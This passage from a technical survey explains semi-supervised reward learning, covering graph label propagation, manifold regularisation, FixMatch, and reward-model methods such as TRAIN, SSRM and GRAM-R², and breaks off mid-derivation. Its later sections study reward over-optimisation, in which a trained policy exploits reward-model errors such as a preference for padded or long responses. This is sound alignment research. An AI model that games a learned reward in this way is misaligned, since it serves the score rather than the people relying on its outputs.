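Clamping treats every label as certain, which doesn't suit noisy preference labels. The method of Zhou and colleagues lets the values of labelled points change as well. It gives each class a column in a matrix *Y*, with a 1 where a point has that label and 0 elsewhere, and repeats

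$$F \leftarrow \alpha S F + (1-\alpha) Y, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}},$$

where *d*ᵢ is the total weight of point *i*'s edges. In each round a point takes a share α of its new value from its neighbours and keeps a share 1 − α of its original label. The values settle at *F* = (1 − α)(*I* − α*S*)⁻¹*Y*, and each point gets the class with the highest value. In their experiments α was 0.99.

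In the example with G, B and E, dividing by the square roots of both totals makes the value for "good" at E 24% of the sum of the two values, compared with 9% under ordinary propagation. G's only edge is weak, and the division makes it count for more. E is still labelled bad, but the two rules could produce different labels in a graph with many isolated good responses.

Zhou and colleagues' method made fewer errors than an SVM, a nearest-neighbour rule or the method of Zhu and colleagues on 3,874 images of handwritten digits, with between 4 and 50 labels. The error rates are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Zhou and colleagues knew of no reliable way to choose settings with so few labels and gave each method the settings that worked best. The only setting they fixed was α in their own method.

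### Manifold regularisation

Label propagation gives values only to the responses in the graph. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, use the graph to train a function that can also score new inputs. With *l* labelled and *u* unlabelled points, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} V(z_i, y_i, f) \;+\; \gamma_A \|f\|_K^2 \;+\; \frac{\gamma_I}{(l+u)^2}\, \mathbf f^{\top} L\, \mathbf f .$$

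The first term is the loss on the labelled points, for instance the squared error. The second penalises functions that vary sharply anywhere in the input space. The third is the graph-Laplacian penalty, where **f** lists the function's values at all the points, and the Laplacian *L* is a diagonal matrix of the totals *d*ᵢ minus the matrix of edge weights. Written out,

$$\mathbf f^{\top} L\, \mathbf f = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big(f(z_i)-f(z_j)\big)^2 ,$$

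so a function pays for every edge whose ends have different values, in proportion to the edge's weight. In the example, keeping G at 1 and B at 0, a value of 0.5 for E costs 0.275 and a value of 0 costs 0.1. The cheapest choice, at 0.091, is the 0.09 that propagation gives. Label propagation is the special case that fits the labels exactly and minimises this penalty alone.

Belkin and colleagues keep the second term because the graph shows only a sample of the manifold, and the problem is ill-posed without that term. The term also provides a fallback when the manifold assumption fails. In a reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss could replace the squared error. Comparisons leave each prompt's scores free to shift by a constant, so edges between responses to different prompts would link scores that the labels leave unconnected.

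On handwritten digits with 50 labelled and 1,957 unlabelled images, an ordinary SVM had an error rate of 23.6%, and adding the graph penalty reduced it to 12.7%. The transductive SVM did worse than the ordinary one, at 26.5%, probably because its search got stuck on a poor labelling.

In another experiment, they trained on recordings of 30 people saying the letters of the alphabet, with labels for only one speaker. The graph penalty clearly improved predictions for the other 29. The gains were smaller but consistent for a second group of speakers who were not in the training data. A reward model's inputs change in a similar way when a policy moves away from the outputs in the graph, though that change can be much larger than the difference between two groups of speakers.

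### Few labels and unlimited unlabelled points

One would expect graph methods to improve as unlabelled points accumulate. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, proved that the standard method breaks down instead. They kept the number of labels fixed, let the number of unlabelled points grow without limit, and shrank σ slowly enough for each point to keep its neighbours. Apart from a constant, the graph penalty then approaches

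$$J(f) = \int \|\nabla f(z)\|^2\, p(z)^2 \, dz ,$$

where ∇*f* is the slope of the function and *p* the density of the data. The density appears squared because the graph penalty is a sum over pairs of points. It makes changes in *f* expensive where data are dense and cheap where they are sparse. A given slope costs a hundred times less in a region with a tenth of the density.

In one dimension, this is consistent with the cluster assumption. Suppose points labelled 0 and 1 lie at opposite ends of a line, and the density *p* is uniform except in a stretch covering a tenth of the length, where it is ten times lower. The best function changes at a rate proportional to 1/*p*², so 92% of the rise from 0 to 1 occurs in that stretch.

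In two or more dimensions, a function can fit every label and still make the same penalty as close to zero as one likes. It takes the same value almost everywhere and changes to the correct label only inside a tiny ball around each labelled point, so it gives no information about any other point. If the ball has radius ε in *d* dimensions, the squared slope inside it is proportional to 1/ε² and its volume to ε^*d*, so the penalty is at most proportional to ε^(*d*−2). Halving the radius halves this bound in three dimensions and divides it by 256 in ten. In two dimensions the bound doesn't shrink with the radius, but a spike with a logarithmic profile still brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

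The random walk gives some intuition for this. As unlabelled points multiply, the particle takes longer and longer to hit one of the few labelled points, but the time it needs to cross between clusters stays finite. It therefore passes through all the clusters before it reaches a label, and its starting point no longer affects which label it reaches.

Nadler and colleagues show the effect with 3,000 points from two well-separated clusters in the plane, with two labelled points in each cluster. Nearly all the predicted values were almost identical, and dividing them at zero, halfway between the labels of −1 and +1, gave an error of 45%. The values differed so little that two ways of solving the same equations gave visibly different answers.

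A well-chosen threshold still separated the clusters, and in a 20-dimensional test the error with the ideal threshold fell slightly as unlabelled points were added. Nadler and colleagues had no explanation for the drop. Separating the clusters helps little with reward learning, which requires estimating how much better one response is than another. Nearly equal rewards give a policy almost nothing to learn from, and magnifying the differences would also magnify the numerical errors.

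The obvious adjustments do not help either. Penalising label errors instead of requiring an exact fit changes nothing, because the spiked function already fits the labels. Keeping σ fixed makes things worse, because the problem then degenerates even in one dimension. The second term in *Manifold Regularization* prevents this degeneracy by penalising narrow spikes, although Nadler and colleagues say it is unclear what the resulting solution assumes about the data.

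The danger depends on the share of points that are labelled. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020) describes the same nearly constant function with sharp spikes when that share is very low. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy produced about 400 outputs for every human comparison, so the share could well be this low in a graph of all its outputs.

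### Repairs to the graph penalty

Most repairs penalise spikes more heavily. Nadler and colleagues suggest penalising higher derivatives by raising the Laplacian to the power (*d* + 1)/2, where *d* is the dimension of the manifold. They also discuss an earlier method that builds the function from a few of the Laplacian's smoothest eigenvectors, which vary slowly over the graph. This method remains well behaved with unlimited data and suits clusters with clear gaps between them. But when the data filled a box uniformly, it was much less accurate for some flat boundaries than for others, because a few smooth eigenvectors can't represent a slanted boundary well.

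Another option is to replace the squared difference across each edge with a higher power *q*. *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016) shows that the solution still degenerates whenever *q* is at most *d*. When *q* is infinite, the solution ignores the density of the data, so the boundary no longer tends to fall in sparse regions. *Consistency of Lipschitz learning with infinite unlabeled data and finite labeled data* (2017) studies this infinite case as a replacement when labels are few, since it avoids the spikes by limiting the steepest change anywhere. *Analysis and algorithms for $\ell_p$-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) develops algorithms for computing solutions with powers between *d* and infinity. To choose a power, a developer would have to estimate *d*, which may be large for responses to varied prompts.

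*Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (Calder and Slepčev, 2018) keeps the squared penalty but greatly increases the weights near labelled points, which penalises sudden jumps there more heavily. It proves that with unlimited unlabelled data the solution is smooth and approaches the known labels continuously. Poisson learning, a more recent method, treats the labels as sources and sinks on the graph instead of fixed values. *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data* (2024) analyses how this method behaves as the data grow.

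These repairs restore the influence of the labels, but they can't make a graph informative if its edges join good responses to bad ones, as with the two programs that differ by one character.

### Propagation with learned weights

Graph neural networks spread information along edges too, but they learn how to use it. In the graph convolutional network that Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2017, each node starts with a list of features, such as a response's embedding. One layer computes

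$$H' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde S\, H\, \Theta\big),$$

where *H* holds the current features of all the nodes, and S̃ is the symmetric matrix *S* of Zhou and colleagues, computed after giving each node an edge to itself. Multiplying by S̃ mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. The matrix Θ recombines the features, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Two layers let a response draw on others up to two edges away.

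Training adjusts Θ to predict the known labels, so the network can learn which features matter, whereas label propagation uses a fixed measure of similarity. For example, the network can learn to discount length if the labelled responses include short good ones and long bad ones, but the labels provide no evidence for doing so if all the good ones are long. Related designs, such as graph attention networks, also learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

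Stacking many layers causes a problem similar to the one Nadler and colleagues found. Repeated mixing makes the features of connected nodes increasingly alike, until the network can hardly distinguish them. Designers therefore often use only a few layers.

### Pseudo-labels, consistency and FixMatch

Developers using large neural networks don't need a graph. The simplest alternative is pseudo-labelling, a modern form of self-training, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own predictions. Researchers first tried self-training in the 1960s.

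Chapelle and colleagues point out that the effect of this self-training loop depends on the learning method used inside it. If the method only minimises the number of training errors, the unlabelled data have no effect, because the model's predictions already match the labels it assigned. If the method maximises the margin, the loop pushes the decision boundary away from the unlabelled points, much as a transductive SVM does.

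Neural networks are usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the label, which is also lower when the model is more confident. If a model gives a response an 80% chance of being good, the pseudo-label is "good", the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and training raises the 80% towards 100%. This moves the boundary away from nearby unlabelled responses, so it tends to settle where there are few of them. Pseudo-labelling therefore relies on the cluster assumption, although it doesn't compute clusters explicitly.

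Consistency training also uses the smoothness assumption. The developer makes two versions of an unlabelled input, for example by shifting an image or paraphrasing a sentence, and penalises the model for predicting different labels. The penalty resembles the graph-Laplacian one, with an edge joining the two versions. It has a similar weakness, since a model that makes the same prediction for every input incurs no penalty. The labelled data rule this out only near the labelled points, unless the network generalises from them.

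FixMatch, a method for classifying images that Kihyuk Sohn, David Berthelot and colleagues at Google published in 2020, combines the two ideas. For each unlabelled image it takes these steps:

1. Make a slightly altered copy, for instance by flipping or shifting the image, and have the model predict its class.
2. If the highest probability is at least a threshold, typically 0.95, take that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise leave the image out of this round.
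3. Make a heavily distorted copy, and train the model to predict the pseudo-label for it.

The total loss is the ordinary loss on labelled images plus a multiple of the loss on the distorted copies. If the model assigns a 97% probability to zero for a lightly shifted image but only 60% after heavy distortion, the loss on that image is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training raises the 60%. If the probability for the shifted copy were only 90%, it would fall below the threshold and the image would add nothing to the loss. More images pass the threshold as the model improves, so easy images get labels first and harder ones later. The distortion matters because it gives the model examples it doesn't already get right, which plain pseudo-labelling may not do.

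To apply this method to rewards, a developer could take pairs of responses and treat "the first is better" and "the second is better" as the two classes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a difference in learned reward of about 2.9 points, so the method would train on the pairs whose learned rewards already differ most.

The developer also needs alterations that leave the true reward unchanged. Flipping a photograph rarely changes what it shows, but even a small change to a proof or program may affect whether it is correct. Even with suitable alterations, the threshold selects pairs only by how confident the model is. If a reward model overvalues length and scores a padded summary three points above a concise one, the pair passes the filter, and the model learns to prefer paraphrases of the padded summary too.

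## Inferring rewards for a fixed pool of data

Semi-supervised reward learning is most likely to work on a fixed pool of data, because the reward model's errors did not affect which data were collected. Researchers have tried it on logs of simulated robots and on collections of responses from people and language models. They usually take a dataset with known rewards or preferences and hide most of them, so they can check the results against them.

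### TRAIN and its graph of robot actions

The robot experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a log of past behaviour and can't try out actions itself. Such logs often contain few rewards or none. *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents TRAIN, which fills in the missing rewards by label propagation.

Each node in TRAIN's graph is a state-action pair, which combines the robot's situation at one moment (such as its joint angles and speed) with the action it took. Qu and colleagues apply the smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions to the rewards of these pairs.

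The hard part is deciding which pairs count as nearby, since some parts of the state affect the reward and others don't. TRAIN measures a separate distance for each part of the state and the action. A function *f*_Θ, with adjustable parameters Θ, then combines the list of distances ℓᵢⱼ between pairs *i* and *j* into one number. The edge between them has the weight

$$W_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(-f_\Theta(\ell_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-f_\Theta(\ell_{ik})\big)} .$$

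Training adjusts Θ so that a weighted average of the other known rewards predicts each labelled pair's reward as closely as possible. Training does not use the unlabelled pairs. In a hammering task, *f*_Θ might depend mostly on the distance between hammer and nail, and hardly on the angle of the elbow. Once the weights are fixed, the propagation formula from the previous section gives all the missing rewards.

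The separate distances greatly improved the resulting policy on the hammering task. The policy scored 4,532 when TRAIN split both states and actions into parts, 3,158 when it split only the states, and 1,034 when it used one distance for the whole state and one for the whole action.

A graph of a million pairs would need a trillion weights, so Qu and colleagues cut each log into consecutive slices and treat each slice as a separate graph. They expect little loss from the slicing, because similar behaviour tends to occur close together in the log. Even a slice of 40,000 pairs took nearly 20 gigabytes of memory.

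In TRAIN, the weights at each node sum to one, so every inferred reward is an average of known rewards and can't lie outside their range. The paper suggests that an inferred reward can exceed the highest known one, but its illustration varies two parts of the formula independently. The limit hardly matters for a log with labels on every kind of behaviour, but it would matter if the policy had become better than anything people had labelled.

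Qu and colleagues tested the method by training policies on the completed logs and measuring the true reward those policies earned. They used 41 tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. TRAIN had the highest average score on 36. It scored 4,532 on hammering, against 3,898 for the best alternative, and 4,016 against 443 on a task that involves inserting an object. It lost on the other five by about 2% or less, for example by 3,435 to 3,508 on pressing a button. Many of its wins were just as narrow. On opening a tap, it scored 4,715 against 4,702, with standard deviations of more than 360.

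These comparisons don't isolate what the graph contributes. One of the three main alternatives ignores rewards and imitates the whole log, and the other two start by giving every unlabelled pair a reward of zero. None uses an ordinary reward model trained on the labelled pairs alone, which might have done well. The comparisons also leave out a policy trained on the complete true rewards, so it is unclear how much the errors in the inferred rewards worsen the learned policy.

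### Why the robot logs were informative

For each Meta-World task, Qu and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and recorded what it did while learning. They then hid the rewards for a random 80% to 90% of the state-action pairs.

An agent that learns from the true reward produces a useful log. The agent moves almost at random at first, then finds a way to hit the nail and repeats it thousands of times with small variations, so successful behaviour forms a dense region in the log. The partial successes in between form chains of similar behaviour. The log therefore resembles data from a demonstrator pursuing the true reward, including the demonstrator's early failures. If the agent had learned from a faulty reward that favoured holding the hammer near the nail, that behaviour would form an equally dense region.

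The labels were favourable too. They were chosen at random, so each kind of behaviour had labels in proportion to how often it occurred. At a labelling rate of 10%, a group of 5,000 similar hammer swings would include about 500 known rewards, enough to correct a misleading cluster. The nearly constant solutions with spikes that Nadler and colleagues described occur when labelled points are very rare, so they were unlikely here, where every task had at least 100,000 known rewards. People could hardly provide that many labels for each new task, and Qu and colleagues found that the inferred rewards became less accurate as the labelled share fell.

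### The lowest reward as a default label

A much simpler way to use unlabelled data is to give all of it the lowest possible reward. Ksenia Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, using a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images. In each of four tasks, such as putting an object into a box, the true reward was 1 once the arm had solved the task and 0 otherwise. The logs held about 8,000 successful and failed episodes per task, and half of these episodes were available for reward learning.

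The reward model had correct labels for every frame of 16 to 47 successful episodes, depending on the task. A model trained on these alone gave inconsistent results, and some policies trained with it did no better than imitating the successful episodes. When the researchers added the unlabelled episodes and marked every frame in them as a failure, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Giving the first model eight times as many labelled episodes helped, but seldom made its policies perform as well.

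Some of those failure labels were wrong, since the unlabelled episodes included successes. Suppose the data contain 50 frames of a completed task correctly labelled 1, and 200 similar frames labelled 0 by default. If every frame counts equally, the best prediction for such frames is 50/250, or 0.2. Frames that appear only in failed attempts get a prediction of 0, so the completed task still ranks higher. The unlabelled episodes probably helped by showing ways of failing that were missing from the successful ones. Positive-unlabelled learning, a related approach, explicitly corrects for the successes in the unlabelled data.

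The researchers labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose among reward models, more than they had used for training.

They also studied episodes that people mark as successful without saying when the success occurs. Their method labels the frames in these episodes 0 up to a certain time and 1 afterwards, and again labels everything else 0. It then splits the data in half, trains a model on each half, and has each model relabel the half it hasn't seen, which keeps a model from just relearning its own labels. Further rounds of relabelling changed the best policies little but improved the worst ones, so choosing a good model became easier.

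Unlabeled data sharing (UDS) uses the same default for general rewards. Qu and colleagues describe it as giving unlabelled data the minimum reward, usually zero, and then reweighting the data to reduce the resulting bias. In their tests, UDS did slightly better than TRAIN on three easy tasks, including pressing a button, but scored 409 on the insertion task, where TRAIN scored 4,016.

How much harm the default does depends on which behaviour gets labelled. Suppose good behaviour has a true reward of 10 and mediocre behaviour has a true reward of 2. If people label 10% of all behaviour at random and the rest counts as 0, the average labels are 1 and 0.2, so the good behaviour still ranks higher. But if people label 1% of the good behaviour and 20% of the mediocre behaviour, the averages are 0.1 and 0.4, and the mediocre behaviour ranks higher. This could easily happen when a policy improves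 faster than people can label its outputs. The default is safer when developers already know that the unlabelled data are poor. Calarina Muslimani and Matthew Taylor proposed a method of this kind in 2025, which trains a reward model on such data before it learns from human feedback.

### Self-training on pairs of responses

For language models, researchers have mostly used self-training. An early version is SSRM, described in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The reward model predicts which of two responses to a prompt is better. Each round keeps only the predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 and retrains the model on them and the trusted labels.

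The pairs came from eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 comparisons. He and colleagues hid most of the labels, so the labelled and unlabelled responses came from the same sources. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons. With a quarter of the labels, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4%. Three rounds of the loop raised this to 62.5%, and training on all the labels gave 65.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model began with a sixteenth of the labels and rose from 68.8% to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for full supervision. The loop closed about three-quarters of the gap to full supervision for the smaller model and almost nine-tenths for the larger one.

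The average scores hide a familiar error, an apparent preference for long responses. He and colleagues note that one chat category in RewardBench tends to favour long responses and another, harder one favours simple responses. In the harder category, the small model scored 50% before any preference training and 36% both after training on the trusted labels and after three rounds of self-training. With full supervision it scored only 37.5%. Self-training spread what the model had learned from the trusted labels, apparently including the preference for length. The larger model did improve in this category, from 41% to 59%, so a more capable model may overcome the error with the same method.

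Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, use self-training for a reward model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Few preference datasets include reasons, so the team first trains a separate model that takes a prompt, two responses and the preference label, and writes reasons for the label. They train this model on 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback, then use it to write reasons for another million labelled comparisons.

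For each comparison they generate four justifications and prefer the one that is most specific to it. The score is

$$-\frac{\log P(\text{justification}\mid \text{comparison and label})}{\log P(\text{justification})} .$$

Suppose two justifications each have a log-probability of −100 on their own. If the comparison raises the first to −50 and the second only to −90, their scores are −0.5 and −0.9, so the first ranks higher. A stock phrase that would suit any comparison gets a low score.

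The unlabelled data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each of three rounds, the reward model labelled 750,000 examples, and Wang and colleagues removed the badly formed ones and kept the 500,000 with the most confident labels. The second model then wrote justifications for those labels. This step can't catch a wrong label, because the model has to justify whichever label it receives. A persuasive justification might also make a wrong label harder for the reward model to unlearn.

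An 8-billion-parameter version reached 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle differences in content and style. A similar reward model trained on the same million labels, without reasons or unlabelled data, reached 79.2%. The difference reflects the combined effects of the reasons, the Stack Exchange data and a final round of training on the human-written feedback. Accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million training examples (labelled and unlabelled) and more slowly from there to 2.5 million.

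### Thresholds for single responses

Many datasets have only one response per prompt, so there is no pair to compare. SSPO, the threshold method of *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, uses single responses, often written by experts, from fine-tuning datasets.

SSPO has no separate reward model. It belongs to a family of methods that train the policy directly on preferences, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known. The learned reward of a response is its average log-probability per token under the policy, times a constant:

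$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{c}{|y|}\,\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

The method estimates how this reward is distributed among the winners and among the losers in the labelled comparisons, and sets the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest responses. The labelled comparisons have the most weight at the start of training, and the single responses gain weight as the reward improves.

A theorem in the paper shows that a threshold can separate all the winners from all the losers with high probability if their average rewards are far enough apart. For 600 comparisons, equal spreads and 95% confidence, the averages would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. Real preference labels are too noisy for that, so in practice SSPO depends on the estimated threshold misclassifying few enough responses. Using a single threshold also assumes that rewards are comparable between prompts, but a routine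 answer to a simple question may be more predictable, word for word, than an excellent answer to an unusual one. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SSPO on 1% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, consistently beat models trained with other methods on 10%.

PerSPL, the method of Xu and colleagues, makes scores more comparable by penalising the reward model when the average score of a labelled pair moves away from zero. For each user, it then fits a rising curve that maps a response's score to the probability that the user would choose it, and keeps only responses whose probability is high or low enough. After each round, it trains a reward model from scratch on the labelled and retained data.

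For users whose comparisons were in the training data, adding unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. The experiments covered ratings, summaries and chatbot conversations, and in each case the unlabelled responses came from the same dataset as the labelled ones.

Xu and colleagues then changed the source of the unlabelled responses. They used simulated users and flipped 20% of the labels to make the task harder. Training on labelled data alone gave an accuracy of 81.5%. Adding unlabelled responses from the six language models that had produced the labelled ones raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The gain fell to 2.1 points when half of the unlabelled responses came from two other language models, and to 0.7 points when all of them did. Switching entirely to those two models therefore removed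 about four-fifths of the gain, even though nobody had trained them to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Labels from a model's activations

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can also indicate which responses people prefer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found that the activations for preferred and rejected responses mostly overlap but have clearly different averages. They fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to 500 labelled pairs. They then used the probe to score both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They call this label propagation, although it doesn't use a graph.

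The pairs came from public preference datasets with their labels hidden. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the probe was correct about 57% to 62% of the time, while people agree with one another on only about 63% of the same data. On another dataset, the probe was correct more than 75% of the time.

Galatolo and Beloucif used DPO to train policies on either the probe's 50,000 labels or the 500 original labels, then had a language model compare their responses to 500 prompts. The probe's labels gave better results for four of the five models and worse results for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters. When trained on the probe's labels, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, won 47% of the comparisons and lost 29%, with the rest tied. Another of the four wins was by 38.0% to 37.6%, a difference of two responses. Only the two largest margins are clearly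 bigger than chance would produce, so the results suggest a benefit for some models and little difference for the others.

With DPO, policies trained on true labels overtook the one trained on the probe's 50,000 labels once they had between 1,000 and 2,500 true labels. The probe's labels were therefore worth roughly two to five times the 500 true labels used to train it, which is a useful gain but far from a hundredfold one. IPO, a similar training method that copes better with wrong labels, sometimes did as well with the probe's labels as with 50,000 true ones.

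The probe depends on activations that separate good responses from bad ones, and earlier preference training can weaken that separation. In data from people in many countries, preferred and rejected responses had different average activations in a model that had only been pretrained. The difference was much smaller or absent in the version that its developers had trained on preferences. Optimising a model for one group's preferences may remove the separation that a semi-supervised method would need to learn another group's.

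### Policies trained on the inferred rewards

A reward model can do well on a fixed test set and still fail once a policy optimises against it. Both robot projects tested trained policies, but they trained them with critic-regularised regression (CRR), a conservative algorithm that imitates actions from the log and gives more weight to those it estimates to be valuable. CRR therefore does little to push the policy towards actions that the log doesn't contain.

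*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* also reports a test with D4PG, an algorithm that searches for the actions with the highest estimated value. With the true reward, D4PG did reasonably well on two of the four tasks and had some success on the other two. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while CRR still did well with the same reward. This first experiment used only one learned reward per task, and D4PG was already the weaker algorithm. Still, the result suggests that a policy that optimises harder can fail with an imperfect reward that is good enough for a policy that stays close to the data.

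Most of the language-model projects did not involve this kind of pressure. Xu and colleagues measured only how accurately PerSPL predicted held-out preferences. The SSPO and probe experiments trained policies on fixed responses, so the policies never generated new outputs for a reward model to score. He and colleagues also used DPO on a fixed dataset. A small language model trained on labels from their improved reward model scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 1.76 when trained on labels from the original. The better labels helped, but both scores are very low.

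Wang and colleagues ran the most demanding test, using their reward model, GRAM-R², to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generated its own responses and learned from their scores. As a stand-in for the true reward, they tracked the scores of another reward model, trained on preference data similar to the final test. With the other reward models they tried, this score soon began to fall while the learned reward kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation. With GRAM-R², both kept rising. The final policy won 15.6% of its comparisons against a standard set of responses, compared with 11.6% for the policy trained with the similar reward model, which used the same labels but no reasons or unlabelled data.

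This is encouraging, although the stand-in is a learned model that makes errors, and much of the improvement may come from the written reasons. Wang and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed while they trained the policy, so the reward model was never trained on responses optimised to score highly under it.

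## How optimisation changes the unlabelled data

Training a policy against a reward model changes the density of the policy's outputs, which in turn changes the predictions of any semi-supervised method that learns from those outputs.

### The density of a trained policy's outputs

The earlier formula for the optimal policy follows from the training objective, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

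Writing r̂(*y*) as β log exp(r̂(*y*)/β) puts both terms inside one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}} .$$

The product in the denominator doesn't sum to one over all outputs. Let *Z* be its sum, and let π\* be the product divided by *Z*, which makes π\* a proper probability distribution. Then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

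The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. This result is well known, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

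*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for the optimised policy as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence from the reward. A semi-supervised learner that treats high density as a sign of quality therefore counts the same evidence twice, because the scores that produced the density came from the original labels.

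The formula also works in reverse. Solving for the learned reward gives

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z .$$

Suppose β is 0.5, and training raises one summary's share of the outputs from 1% to 20% while another's falls from 10% to 5%. The first summary's learned reward must be 0.5 × (ln 20 − ln 0.5), or about 1.8 points, above the second's. Anyone can recover such differences by comparing outputs from before and after training, without access to the reward model.

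Real policies only approximate π\*, because developers stop training early and a neural network can't represent every distribution. Training still moves them in the same direction, by making high-scoring outputs more common.

### Smoothness, clusters and manifolds after training

In the limit that Nadler and colleagues derived for graph methods, a change in predicted reward costs its squared slope times the squared density of the data. *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) describes the squared density as a diffusion coefficient, which lets labels spread quickly through dense regions. Substituting the exponential formula gives a penalty proportional to

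$$\int \|\nabla f(z)\|^2\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)^2\; e^{2\hat r(z)/\beta}\, dz ,$$

where *p*_ref is the density of the reference policy's outputs. This is a derivation, not a published finding, and it assumes that neighbouring outputs have similar learned rewards.

At β = 0.5, a region that the old model scored one point higher than its surroundings becomes e², or about 7.4, times denser relative to them, and the penalty for changes in reward there becomes e⁴, or about 55, times larger. Training therefore pushes the new reward model hardest to give similar scores to the outputs that the policy produces most often, which is where it most needs to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

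For example, suppose summaries lie along a line from short to long, and the reference policy produces every length equally often. People have labelled the shortest one 0 and the longest one 1, and the true reward rises evenly between them. A graph method that uses the reference policy's outputs correctly gives the middle summary 0.5. Now suppose the old model scores the longer half one point higher, and the policy trains against it at β = 0.5. The slope of the predicted reward is inversely proportional to the squared density, so 98% of the rise now occurs in the shorter half. The middle summary gets 0.98, and all longer ones get between 0.98 and 1.

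If the longest summary were labelled 0 and the shortest 1, the same calculation would give the middle summary 0.02. The density determines how far a label spreads, and the label's value determines whether the region is scored too high or too low. Scoring it too high is the more likely mistake, because the old model probably learned to give the region high scores from favourable labels there.

Optimisation also weakens the cluster assumption. Under the reference policy, a gap between two clusters may reflect a real difference, such as that between handwritten 0s and 1s. Training multiplies the density by exp(r̂/β), which can fill a real gap or create a false one. At β = 0.5, a gap with a tenth of the surrounding density disappears if the old reward model scores the outputs in it 1.15 points above their neighbours. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 points is enough. A dip of the same size in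 the learned reward lowers the density tenfold, creating a gap where there was none.

Suppose the reference policy produces two adjoining groups of summaries equally often, with no gap between them. The old model scores the padded group 1.5 points above the plain group, but 40% of the padded summaries are bad. At β = 0.5, about 953 of every 1,000 outputs come from the padded group. The density now falls twentyfold at the border between the groups, so a learner that places its boundary where data are sparse will place it there. It then gives all 953 padded summaries the same label, although about 381 of them are bad. The boundary reproduces the old model's distinction between the groups, but appears to come independently from the data.

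Methods based on the manifold assumption may have few or no labels near the trained policy's outputs, because developers usually collect labels on the reference policy's outputs and training can move the policy to a different part of the surface. Suppose one kind of output makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, and the old model scores it five points above everything else. A set of 1,000 labelled reference outputs has a 90% chance of containing no outputs of this kind, but at β = 0.5 they make up 69% of the trained policy's outputs.

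Once optimisation moves the policy's outputs away from the labelled data, the unlabelled data cover the new region densely but provide no labels for it. Label propagation either leaves the new region without values or takes them all from the few edges that connect it to the labelled region. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the mismatch between the outputs the reward model was trained on and those it later scores.

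### How training selects for errors

Training favours every output with a high learned reward, whether the score reflects a high true reward or a large error. A simple example, derived from the exponential formula, shows how much of each the policy gains.

Let the learned reward be the true reward *r* plus an error *e*. Under the reference policy, both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The exponential weight then splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. For the true reward,

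$$e^{-r^2/2}\; e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2},$$

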